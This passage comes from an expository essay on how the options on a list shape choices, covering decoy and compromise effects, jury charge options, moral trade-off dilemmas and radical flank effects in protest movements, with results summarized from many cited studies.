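Hao and Lewis had to drop a dilemma about which of three survivors to rescue, because in more than 40 percent of pairs people chose the supposed decoy at least once. They also dropped a dilemma about firing an employee, where this happened in 26 or 18 percent of pairs, depending on the type of decoy.

The reason may be that people rank the attributes differently. Suppose the sheriff can release one of three men. The first robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet, the second robbed a child to help his own sick child, and the third robbed a child to help a sick parent. Most people think a sick child is a better excuse than a sick parent, so for them the third man is a decoy for the second. For someone who thinks the opposite, the second is a decoy for the third.

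To see how much this mattered, Hao and Lewis simulated 500 people, giving each the rankings of one of the 57 students. They worked out which option, if any, was a decoy for each simulated person, then generated choices at rates taken mainly from Wedell's gambles. The simulation reproduced much of the variation between dilemmas in how often people switched towards the target and how often they chose the intended decoy, but the simulated people were less consistent than the real ones. Because the simulation assumed that a true decoy shifts choices towards the target, it helps explain where decoys fail but not why they work. Rath and colleagues similarly traced inconsistent results with shapes to whether the target really dominated the decoy.

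The simulation also suggests how easily a decoy can arise by accident. With two attributes and four levels of each, there are 560 possible lists of three options. In 316, one option is best, so there is no real dilemma. Another 128, or 23 percent, have a target, a competitor and a decoy. Real lists aren't drawn at random, but a drafter who merges proposals from several people can expect to find some decoys among them.

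### Donations and a lake

*Three is better than two* (Pittarello, Caserotti and Rubaltelli, 2020) reports five experiments in which a total of 2,503 people chose one charitable appeal from a list of two or three. The third appeal resembled the most beneficial one but was clearly worse. When it was on the list, more people chose the most beneficial appeal, and people rated that appeal as more beneficial and somewhat less costly.

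The result held when people could decline to donate or give any amount they wished, when the ratings of the appeals were unclear, and when the target was a bundle of unrelated products. Pittarello and colleagues recommend decoys to charities as a free way to increase giving. A decoy may well direct money to where it does the most good, but it does so by making a gift seem more beneficial without changing the gift itself.

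How people weigh options may change even without a decoy. In *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019) found that showing two appeals together instead of separately made people see more benefit in helping the cause they ranked as more important. It also made helping that cause seem less costly, regardless of the actual cost.

A survey about public spending on nature gives the clearest evidence that a decoy can violate regularity in a policy choice. In *Decoy Effects in Choice Experiments and Contingent Valuation*, Bateman, Munro and Poe (2008) interviewed 294 visitors to Ranworth Broad, a lake in the east of England. They randomly assigned visitors to choose from either two or three plans for managing the lake.

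| Plan | Extra birds | Extra plant cover | Share with two plans | Share with three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plants (competitor) | 100 | 30% | 50% | 31% |
| More birds (target) | 150 | 20% | 50% | 69% |
| Decoy | 140 | 15% | – | Less than 1% |

Only one person chose the decoy, but adding it raised the target's share by 19 percentage points. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after Bateman and colleagues controlled for income, age and membership of environmental groups.

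The visitors then stated how much extra tax they would pay for the plan they had chosen. Those who chose the target offered £18.49 on average without the decoy and £24.61 with it. Those who chose the competitor offered £15.45 on average without the decoy and £13.81 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Governments use surveys like this to put a money value on things that nobody sells, so a poorly chosen third plan could distort the estimated benefits of a policy as well as the vote. However, nobody had to pay, and visitors to a nature reserve may not represent taxpayers. In 1997, Kaisa Herne had reported decoy effects in hypothetical policy choices.

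### Choosing between people

An employer's shortlist is also a menu, and who is on it can affect which candidates get fair consideration. In *Social Decoys*, Chang and Cikara (2018) ran seven online experiments in which 6,312 people imagined hiring a consultant. One candidate was warmer and the other was more competent, with hearts and stars showing their scores. Some participants also saw a third candidate, the decoy, who scored slightly lower than one of the first two on both qualities.

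Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to hire each candidate. The table shows each candidate's average rating without a decoy and with a decoy that resembled them.

| Candidates | Warm candidate | Competent candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.73 → 5.13 | 5.67 → 5.90 |
| Men, repeated | 5.24 → 5.53 | 5.78 → 5.89 |
| Women | 5.46 → 5.52 | 5.72 → 5.98 |
| Men, at a firm that values aptitude | 4.62 → 5.05 | 6.11 → 6.15 |
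| Men, at a firm that values attitude | 5.92 → 6.15 | 4.38 → 4.39 |

Only the warm man's gains in the first, second and fourth rows are fairly clear, and the one in the second row is doubtful given the number of comparisons. Decoys sometimes worked by lowering the rival's rating instead. Among the women, the competent candidate's decoy lowered the warm candidate's rating from 5.46 to 5.16.

Chang and Cikara conclude that decoys help most when a candidate defies a stereotype, such as a warm man or a competent woman. The results fit this conclusion, but the effects were small and uneven. Participants who saw a decoy always rated it first, so rating a weak candidate may have affected their later ratings. Participants also did not have to pick anyone, so the experiments show a change in ratings but cannot show whether decoys would change who gets the job.

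### Why a worse option can matter

One explanation is that a decoy gives people an easy reason for their choice, because A is clearly better than its decoy even when people could argue about whether it is better than B. Itamar Simonson, who proposed this in 1989, predicted that the effect would be stronger when people expect others to judge their decision, which would be a concern for a panel that must publish its reasons. None of the ethical experiments described here tested this prediction by making only some people justify their choices. Honeybees and slime moulds also show the attraction effect, so a need for reasons can't be the whole explanation.

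Another possibility is that the decoy changes how large a difference seems. A saves 25 people and B saves 33. When they are the only options, that difference of eight is the whole range. A decoy that saves 22 widens the range to 11, so A's shortfall is only 73 percent of it and may look less serious. If this were enough to explain the effect, any option that widened the range in this way should help A, even one that B also dominated. Hao and Lewis's control decoys were of this kind, and they did not help A. The estimate for the control was imprecise, with plausible values from 18 to 58 percent, but it counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

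A decoy might also draw attention to the attribute on which the target is strong. Chang and Cikara tested this without decoys. They showed 970 people facts from two résumés over 30 rounds, and varied how many rounds were about warmth. The warm candidate's rating was 4.50 when a fifth of the rounds were about warmth, 5.43 when half were, and 6.22 when four-fifths were. People experienced in evaluating résumés were affected just as much. An earlier version with hearts and stars produced much smaller differences.

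This shows that attention can change a preference, but it doesn't show that decoys work by changing attention. If they did, a decoy should most help a candidate whose strength people would otherwise neglect. The warm man's gains fit this, because people usually care more about competence when hiring. But the competent man's decoy should then have helped him when the firm valued attitude, and it hardly changed his rating. His rating rose only with a more extreme candidate, who was not plainly worse than him.

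Another explanation is that people compare two options at a time on a single attribute and keep a rough count of the wins. A beats the decoy with a 35 percent chance of saving 20 people on both attributes, while B beats it only on the number saved, so the decoy gives A one more win than B. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) cites eye-tracking evidence that people compare options in this way.

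If the comparisons build up over time, the effect should be weaker when people hurry. Hao and Lewis's participants did answer faster and switch less in the third experiment, but memory could explain both. *Fast then Slow* found the opposite pattern: the effect was strongest in the first few seconds. In *Attraction comes from many sources*, Marini, Ansani and Paglieri (2020) argue that researchers need data besides people's choices to identify the process.

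### When the comparison is sensible

Comparing options in this way could be a good strategy for someone who can't judge their values accurately. Farmer and colleagues illustrate this with a person who knows only how the options rank on each attribute. With the same decoy, the chances of success rank A, decoy, B, and the numbers saved rank B, A, decoy. A must have a higher expected value than the decoy, which leaves three possible orders:

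1. A, decoy, B
2. A, B, decoy
3. B, A, decoy

A beats B in two of the three orders. If the orders are equally likely, the decoy has raised the probability that A is better than B from one-half to two-thirds. A person with rough estimates of both plans would be right to lean towards A.

If this explanation is right, the effect should fade as the difference in value becomes obvious. Farmer and colleagues tested this with gambles whose expected values ranged from 8 to 17 points. Decoys had a reliable effect when the two main gambles were equal or differed by 3 points, but not when they differed by 6 or 9. In a later experiment that described the gambles in words, some effect remained when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other, though only after the researchers excluded people who often chose decoys, and it disappeared when one was worth four times as much. So a decoy can lead people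 to a worse option, but probably not to a much worse one. Other explanations also imply that the effect should fade, since a large difference in value gives people a good reason to choose and leaves fewer ties to break.

Hao and Lewis favor this explanation, which Lewis helped to develop. They point out that students who more often switched towards the target made choices with higher expected values in the gambles, though not in the rescue plans. This is weaker support than it seems, because some of the correlation was built into the measure. The two main gambles had almost the same expected value, so a student could lose much expected value only by choosing decoys, and a pair in which a student chose a decoy could not count as a target switch.

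Carelessness and a simple range effect are therefore poor explanations for the results of the ethical experiments, but the experiments don't show whether people are looking for a reason, counting wins or drawing a sensible inference. A further experiment could test for the inference by telling some people that the third plan, the decoy, was picked at random from all the proposals, and others that an official who prefers A had added it. The inference is sound only if the decoy comes from the same pool as the other plans. An official can always invent a worse version of A, so finding one on the list is no evidence about B. People drawing a sensible inference should be less influenced by the official's decoy than by the random one, while people counting wins should respond to both the same way.

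### Taking the decoy off the list

A drafter can't rely on a longer list to weaken a decoy's effect. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* reports that the effect persisted in choices among more options and that two decoys worked better than one, although adding more decoys after that weakened it. Removing dominated options is safer, but the dilemma about the survivors shows that a drafter may be wrong about which options are dominated. Before removing one, the drafter can show it to a few people beside the option that seems to dominate it and ask whether anyone prefers it, and why. If someone values an attribute that the list doesn't mention, such as a rescue route that avoids a hospital, the drafter should keep the option and add the attribute. If the rules require every proposal to appear, the drafter can put the dominated ones in an appendix and name the better plan beside each.

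## Placing an option in the middle

A drafter who has removed every dominated option can still change a choice by deciding where the list starts and ends. Suppose the council in the flooded valley has decided to build a levee and asks 100 citizens how high it should be. A higher levee protects more homes but costs more and takes up more farmland. Each citizen has a favorite height and prefers heights closer to it. One official lists 2, 3 and 4 meters, while another lists 3, 4 and 5.

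| Height | Citizens whose favorite it is | Votes on the list of 2, 3 and 4 | Votes on the list of 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 meters | 20 | 20 | – |
| 3 meters | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| 4 meters | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| 5 meters | 25 | – | 25 |

The 3-meter levee is in the middle of the first list and at the low end of the second. It gets more votes in the second list because the people who wanted 2 meters have nothing lower to choose. The winner changes from 4 meters to 3, although nobody has changed their mind.

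If people have settled views of this kind, an option should lose votes when it moves from the end of a list to the middle. The compromise effect draws votes to the middle option instead. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed that this effect can be strong enough for the option to gain votes overall.

### The same product in two positions

Simonson asked 372 American students to choose among everyday products. Five calculators ranged from one with 8 functions and a 1 percent chance of needing repair to one with 40 functions and a 9 percent chance. Each student saw three neighboring calculators. Simonson set up the mouthwash choices the same way, with scores for freshening breath and killing germs. Some products could appear at either end of a list, so they have two figures in the middle column.

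| Product | Share at an end of the list | Share in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator with 16 functions | 26% | 48% |
| Calculator with 24 functions | 36% and 47% | 45% |
| Calculator with 32 functions | 29% | 40% |
| Mouthwash scoring 70 and 70 | 17% | 42% |
| Mouthwash scoring 80 and 60 | 11% and 52% | 47% |
| Mouthwash scoring 90 and 50 | 36% | 38% |

Fixed rankings don't explain the change in the first row well, because at least 22 percent of students would have to rank 32 functions first, 16 second and 24 last. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average about 17 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

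The extreme option doesn't have to be available. Simonson offered students a choice between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the list also described an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66 percent chose the 12-hour one. When it described an unavailable 16-hour battery, 40 percent did. So an official who mentions a 2-meter levee only to rule it out may make a 3-meter one look moderate.

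### Why people choose the middle

One explanation is that people dislike extremes because they give more weight to disadvantages than to advantages of the same size. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) describes this as loss aversion applied to comparisons between options. The original rescue plans show how it could work. Each step from B to A to E rescues 30 more people but lowers the crew's chance of returning unhurt by 5 points. In this example, each of these amounts counts as one unit, and each disadvantage counts double.

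With only A and B, each plan is one unit better and one unit worse than the other, so both score 1 − 2 = −1. With E on the list, each plan has two rivals:

- A scores (1 − 2) + (1 − 2) = −2.
- B scores (1 − 2) + (2 − 4) = −3.
- E scores (2 − 4) + (1 − 2) = −3.

A now leads because it is never far behind another option on any criterion. There is some evidence that comparing options emphasizes their disadvantages. *Panacea or Pandora's Box?* describes an experiment in which people would pay an average of $143 for a round-trip flight when they considered one destination alone, but $116 when they considered four together.

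Another explanation is that a middle option is easier to defend. Simonson told some of the students that a booklet would list their choices by name and that their class would evaluate them, and promised the others confidentiality. Decoys had a much larger effect on the students who expected to be judged. Among them, a beer or car's share was about 41 points higher with its own decoy than with its rival's, compared with about 24 points among students who chose in confidence.

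The results for middle options were mixed. In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was clearly stronger among those who expected an evaluation. In the main experiment, the difference was only 2.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Simonson notes that the warning had less effect on students at two of the three universities, and that the difference was reliable at the third. This may explain the weak overall result, but Simonson looked at the universities separately only after seeing that result.

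Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice. They thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify, perhaps because it isn't the best at anything. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy". A panel member who fears criticism may therefore choose a middle plan without having a good argument for it.

People may also infer that the middle option suits a typical person. A citizen who knows nothing about levees might assume that the list runs from the lowest sensible height to the highest, and that an ordinary village needs something in between. That is reasonable if the list covers the sensible range. But Simonson's students knew that calculators on the market had between 6 and 98 functions, and they still favored the middle of their list, which was well below the middle of the market. They can't have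 been guessing the market's range from the list, though they may have assumed that the listed models were the popular ones.

The effect doesn't seem to come from laziness. When 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing, 71 percent of the transcripts that ended in a middle choice were longer than the median, compared with 32 percent of the others. Students who took the middle option also said more often that the decision was hard. But Simonson and two colleagues later suggested that avoiding extremes is an ingrained habit, according to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review. People could think hard about a choice and still fall back on a habit when they can't decide.

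An option may look moderate for reasons other than its position. The 2004 paper on extremeness aversion found that people see an option with equal ratings on both attributes as the compromise, even when it isn't in the middle. Equal ratings don't always persuade people to choose an option, since Simonson's mouthwash with two scores of 70 was chosen only 17 percent of the time when it was at the end of a list. A drafter who scores plans out of 100 should still check whether one of them looks balanced only because of how the scales work.

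### Verdicts, settlements and policies

The law sorts many crimes into grades, so a verdict can also be a middle option. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on legal choices and finds that people judged the same option more favorably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme. According to *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship* (Brest, 2006), one experiment had mock jurors choose between two grades of homicide or among three, because jurisdictions differ in how many they recognize. The number of grades strongly affected the jurors' choices.

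A prosecutor in a homicide trial could exploit the compromise effect by adding a graver charge that the evidence barely supports. The previously gravest charge would then be in the middle, and jurors might see it as a moderate verdict. A shift toward that charge would be hard to defend, because the jurors would have learned nothing new about the killing.

Adding a lesser charge, by contrast, can change verdicts without any juror making a mistake. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* cites an experiment by the psychologist Neil Vidmar in which 54 percent of simulated jurors acquitted when first-degree murder was the only charge, but only 8 percent did when they could convict of something less serious. A juror who thinks the defendant committed manslaughter should acquit if the only charge is first-degree murder, but convict if manslaughter is also an option.

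The same article discusses the Algiers Motel trial, in which a Detroit police officer faced a murder charge. The judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter, although both the prosecution and the defense objected. The jury acquitted him, and many lawyers believed the lack of those options was the direct cause.

It therefore seems sensible to let a jury consider every verdict that the evidence could support, and to leave out more serious charges that it could not support. Judges could also ask jurors to decide on each charge separately, but the other charges on the list might still influence them. *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, by Mott and Solomon, found that mock jurors were less likely to say someone had caused harm "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead. Mentioning one charge can therefore change how jurors understand another. Real juries also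 discuss a case before they vote, which may strengthen or weaken these effects.

Kelman and colleagues tested dominated options too. Stanford undergraduates advised a professor who believed that a university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, describe the three settlement offers:

- an affirmative action plan for her department, with no damages and no admission of wrongdoing
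- a public admission of wrongdoing and $45,000 in damages
- a public admission of wrongdoing and a $35,000 donation to her favorite charity

Half of the students recommended the $45,000 when they saw only the first two offers. When they saw all three, the share was 74 percent according to *Panacea or Pandora's Box?* and 76 percent according to Bordalo and colleagues. The donation is the decoy, because the professor could accept the $45,000, give away $35,000 and keep the rest. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the smaller sum draws attention to the larger one.

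*Panacea or Pandora's Box?* reports a similar result with law students, who imagined a dispute with a business partner over a painting. When the alternative was to sell the painting and split the proceeds, 35 percent would let the partner keep it for an immediate $20,000. The share choosing the immediate payment rose to 70 percent when a third option was the same $20,000 in four annual payments.

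The political scientist Kaisa Herne tested both kinds of added option using hypothetical policies in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997). People moved toward the target both when it dominated the new policy and when the new policy made it a compromise. Unlike a dominated policy, an extreme one may have real supporters, as the 2-meter levee does, so a drafter can't simply remove it.

Herne (1999) found that both effects persisted when people chose among gambles for real money. The effects therefore don't depend on choices being hypothetical, although a gamble, unlike a policy, affects only the person who chooses it.

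### Dilemmas that allow a partial sacrifice

A middle choice isn't always a mistake. In the footbridge dilemma, a bystander either pushes the man or doesn't, but many real conflicts let people trade some of one good for some of another. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested what people do when a dilemma allows this.

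Researchers asked 1,745 American adults to consider a war that one country is certain to win. Bombing the other country's civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if there is no bombing, and almost none die if the bombing kills 4 million civilians. People could choose either extreme or sacrifice 1, 2 or 3 million civilians.

Each person judged 21 versions with different death tolls for each of two stories, which differed in who was willing to take part in the war. In the basic story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the changed story, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Roughly half the participants saw each change, and the order of the two stories varied.

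Seventy-one percent of people gave at least one intermediate answer. Careless clicking can't explain this, because most of them did so repeatedly. The result counts against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that the thought of harming someone sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against other values. If that were true, people should have chosen one extreme or the other.

Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. Two of their versions show how answers could be inconsistent. The table gives the number of soldiers saved, in millions, for each number of civilians spared.

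| | No civilians spared | 1 million spared | 2 million spared | 3 million spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second version | 7 | 3 | 0 | – |

Suppose someone spares no civilians in the first version and 1 million in the second. The first answer implies that saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 1 million civilians and saving 4 million soldiers, and therefore also better than sparing 1 million civilians and saving only 3 million soldiers. But the second answer ranks that last outcome above saving 7 million soldiers, and therefore above saving 6 million, which contradicts the first answer.

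A person could make up to 152 such violations across the 21 versions, and simulated people who answered at random typically made 61. Among the real people who gave intermediate answers, 58 to 64 percent made none, depending on the story, and about 90 percent made seven or fewer.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an intuitive system for balancing moral values. They argue that no inflexible rule could produce such consistent compromises. But one simple rule could: always choose the exact midpoint between the extremes. Apart from rounding, this is the same as choosing the answer with the largest value of

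civilians spared × soldiers saved,

so it never produces a contradiction. Consistency alone therefore can't distinguish a considered balance from a habit of taking the middle.

How the answers changed is better evidence. People on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, whereas someone who always took the midpoint would save half the soldiers in every version. The answers also depended on who was willing to fight. Guzmán and colleagues estimated the weight that the average answers gave to civilians' lives, where 0.5 means equal weight with soldiers' lives. It was 0.61 in the basic story, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Some people may still have favored the middle out of habit, but the group as a whole was weighing the lives at stake.

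Dilemmas with only two options can hide a preference for a compromise. Someone who thinks it right to sacrifice 2 million civilians has to answer "none" or "all 4 million", and a researcher may then classify that person as a strict opponent of harm or a strict utilitarian. In the six of 21 versions that offered only the two extremes, more people chose to sacrifice the civilians as the number of soldiers saved per civilian rose. A forced answer may therefore show only which extreme a person prefers at a particular ratio of soldiers saved to civilians sacrificed.

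If people's answers shift when the ends of the list change, they may be choosing an option because it is in the middle. Researchers could test this in the war dilemma by removing the option of sacrificing all 4 million civilians from half the lists. People who chose 2 million because it seemed right would have no reason to change their answer, while those who chose it for its position might move toward a smaller sacrifice.

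### Who decided where the ends lie?

Anyone checking a list with a moderate-looking option should ask how its endpoints were set. The war dilemma has natural endpoints, because nobody can sacrifice fewer than zero civilians and sacrificing more than 4 million would save no more soldiers. In the levee example, an official chose the endpoints, and which option won depended on whether the list started at 2 or 3 meters.

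The checker can ask which options lie just beyond each end of the range and why they were left out. Engineers may have found that a 2-meter levee would fail in an ordinary flood, which is a good reason to start at 3 meters. The belief that nobody would want an option is a weaker reason to omit it, unless someone has asked. The checker should also ask whether an extreme option is a serious proposal, since campaigners sometimes demand more than they expect to get.

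When the options differ mainly in amount, the council can avoid choosing a lowest and highest option by asking citizens for a number. It could tell them what each extra meter of levee would cost and protect, ask how high the levee should be, and take the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked by height. In the invented example, the median is 4 meters. That height would beat 3 meters by 55 votes to 45 and 5 meters by 75 to 25, but it loses when the official lists all three.

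## Including an extreme option or a radical group

Suppose the council in the flooded valley is considering a ban on new building near the river, and a campaigner wants to add a more drastic option, demolishing the houses already there. Compared with demolition, the ban may look moderate and gain support. But people may also see the ban as a first step towards demolition and turn against it.

Most research on this question concerns protest movements. A radical flank effect is a change in support for a moderate group or position caused by a more extreme one on the same side. It is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it. Psychologists would call a positive effect an example of contrast, because people judge the moderates against the radicals and notice the difference. A negative effect is an example of assimilation, in which dislike of the radicals spreads to others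 on their side.

### Money for the civil rights movement

Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975 for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable. Herbert Haines tested the idea in a 1984 study of fundraising by American civil rights organizations. A common view was that black militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt the moderates, and Haines looked for signs of this in the organizations' outside income. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) describes this income as money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, government and other sources.

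White donors gave the moderates more money as militancy grew, whereas a backlash would have reduced their income. Haines argued in a later book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, that radicalism had made mainstream organizations more successful.

The timing doesn't prove that the radicals caused the increase. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already winning more attention and support. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads about radicals.

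### Radical tactics and radical aims

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments. One had 1,116 participants, who read about two animal rights groups. The other had 1,656, who read about two climate groups. In each experiment, everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. The first group's aims and tactics were each either moderate or radical, which gave four versions of its description.

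In the animal rights experiment, the moderate aim was to improve factory farms and reduce meat eating, and the radical aim was to end all use of animals for food. Activists with moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

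| Rating of the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed, climate (100-point scale) | 19.1 | 14.9 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Each increase in support was about 0.14 standard deviations. About 54 percent of the time, a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a random person who had not.

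The first group's aims made no reliable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Yet radical aims cut support for the first animal rights group from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than radical tactics caused (3.94 to 2.99). So appearing alongside an unpopular group was not enough to help the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what activists do than from their mission statements.

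Simpson and colleagues also estimated how much of the increase in support came from contrast. In the proposed explanation, radical tactics make the moderates look less radical, so people identify with them more and then support them more. In the climate experiment, this process accounted for between 0.6 and 1.9 points of the 3.8-point increase. The estimate assumes that the causes run in that order. The researchers measured how much people identified with the moderates but did not manipulate it, and some people may identify with a group because they already support it.

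The design limits what a drafter can conclude from these experiments, because participants read about the groups in quick succession, which probably encouraged contrast, and nobody read about the moderates alone. The experiments therefore compare presenting the moderates alongside a radical group with presenting them alongside a peaceful one. They don't show what happens when a radical group joins a movement that had none.

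### A week of blocked motorways

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that campaigned against new oil and gas licenses, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and commissioned a survey that formed the basis of a 2024 article by Ostarek and colleagues. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people on November 4, three days before the protests began, and 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. The moderate organization in the survey was Friends of the Earth.

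Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Social Change Lab interpreted this as a positive radical flank effect.

However, awareness of the radicals can explain only roughly a third of the increase in support. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 extra points of support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would raise support by about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. The United Nations climate conference COP27, held during the same two weeks, is an obvious possible cause of the rest.

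The conference could also have produced the link with awareness, if people who followed climate news closely heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference. Social Change Lab replies that these people should then have become more supportive of climate policies too. Support for those policies rose overall, from 4.28 to 4.49, but no more among people whose awareness had increased more. The relationship was slightly negative, though chance could explain it. The reply is reasonable, but the survey had no comparison group that the protests had not reached. It also asked people about both organizations together, which may have sharpened the contrast.

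### Replications and contrary results

Later experiments give mixed results on whether a radical group increases support for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had people read a fictional news story about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. When the second group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.36 when both were peaceful. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times as large as the effect in the American experiments. In a second study, about an anti-fracking movement, the radicals lost support but the moderates did not gain any.

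Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). This result casts doubt on an effect of 0.50, but a study of that size would detect an effect of 0.14 only about one time in eight.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment with 8,001 people. It compared a control condition with four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies, and more extreme protests caused larger reductions. If the researchers divided people evenly, each condition had about 1,600,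 which should have been enough to detect a gain as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

Whether radicals damage the cause itself is also uncertain, although studies consistently find that they lose support for themselves. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in *The activist's dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduced support for a movement in all six of their experiments and for its central cause in five. But Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for animal rights or climate policy. In a German survey experiment, Joly found that people disapproved of obstructive protests but supported the activists' goals as much as before. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar result from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain.

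A 2025 systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups can either help or harm moderates. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, the review concluded that moderates are more likely to suffer when radicals are violent. Violence can't be the whole explanation, since moderates gained in two experiments in which the radicals threw stones or hurt someone. The result may also depend on whether people see the moderates and radicals as separate groups. A British minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and voters who believed such a claim would have no moderate group to contrast with the radicals.

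### Contrast, acceptability and bargaining

A ban on building could look milder beside a proposal for demolition without any shift in the "Overton Window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. Writers on radical flanks often treat several mechanisms, including these two, as one. Social Change Lab, for example, describes making moderates look more palatable by comparison as shifting the Overton Window.

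If contrast is at work, people see the moderate position differently because they compare it with the extreme one. They have learned nothing new about the moderate position, and its consequences are the same. Contrast is a menu effect in the strict sense, and removing the extreme option from view should weaken it.

Acceptability concerns what people think they can support without others condemning them. Someone who privately favors the building ban may keep quiet until they hear neighbors openly discussing demolition. They could learn that the ban is acceptable from the list of options or from a conversation in a shop. Acceptability can also increase support for the extreme position itself, which contrast does not predict. In the experiment reported in *Extreme Justifications Fuel Polarization*, people could split money equally or discriminate against a supporter of the opposing political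 party. Those who read extreme justifications for discrimination discriminated more and gave more extreme justifications themselves.

Simpson and colleagues found that people who read about radical climate tactics expected others to support the moderates more. When the analysis controlled for this expectation, the remaining effect of radical tactics on people's own support was negative, which suggests that some assimilation also occurred. But people may simply have assumed that others shared their opinion.

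Bargaining pressure can work without changing anyone's opinion. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, mention the argument that disruption works by making it worse for decision-makers to resist a demand than to concede it. Suppose that granting the moderates' demand would cause a minister 10 units of financial and political trouble, while refusing would cause 6, so the minister refuses. If blockades raise the trouble from refusing to 14, and would end once the moderates got what they wanted, the minister has a good reason to give way. The blockades have changed the consequences of refusing, not merely how the options look.

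Haines's income figures can't separate these mechanisms. White donors may have thought that moderate civil rights leaders now looked reasonable, or they may have wanted to strengthen the leaders they preferred to negotiate with. Just Stop Oil's influence is also unclear. Only 16 percent of the British public viewed it favorably in a 2023 survey, yet it ended its disruptive protests in 2025, claiming that it had won its demand for a ban on new licenses. Berglund and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the political parties would have acted differently without it, so this may not be a case of an unpopular group bargaining successfully.

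### An extreme option can take votes

People can support a radical group and a moderate one at the same time, but on a ballot that allows only one choice, someone who votes for the extreme option can't also vote for the moderate one.

Suppose 53 of 100 citizens would vote for the building ban and 47 for no new rules. When demolition is added as an option, 2 of the 47 switch to the ban because it looks moderate by contrast, but 12 of the 53 switch to demolition. The ban now gets 43 votes, no new rules 45 and demolition 12. The ban loses, even though 55 citizens now want some restriction. A moderate option gains votes only if more people switch to it from the other side than leave it for the extreme option.

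Research on policies and candidates suggests that an extreme option changes how people see the others. In six survey experiments on American politics, adding an extreme policy made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and increased support for them. *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (2017) reports three experiments in Israel in which voters saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared alongside. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a protest group's radical aims did not help the moderates. Perhaps aims matter more when people have no tactics to judge, as with an option on a ballot. An extreme option can also put a moderate one in the middle of the list, where the compromise effect may help it.

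### Deciding whether to list it

If a sizeable number of people hold an extreme position and could carry it out, leaving it off the menu forces them to choose something else, and the results misrepresent them. *Extremism at the center* (2025) describes a similar problem with surveys that ask people to place themselves on a left-right scale. The midpoint may combine moderates with populists, whose views the scale doesn't capture. On the council's form, someone who wants demolition might choose the ban as the nearest alternative, and the council would mistake them for a moderate.

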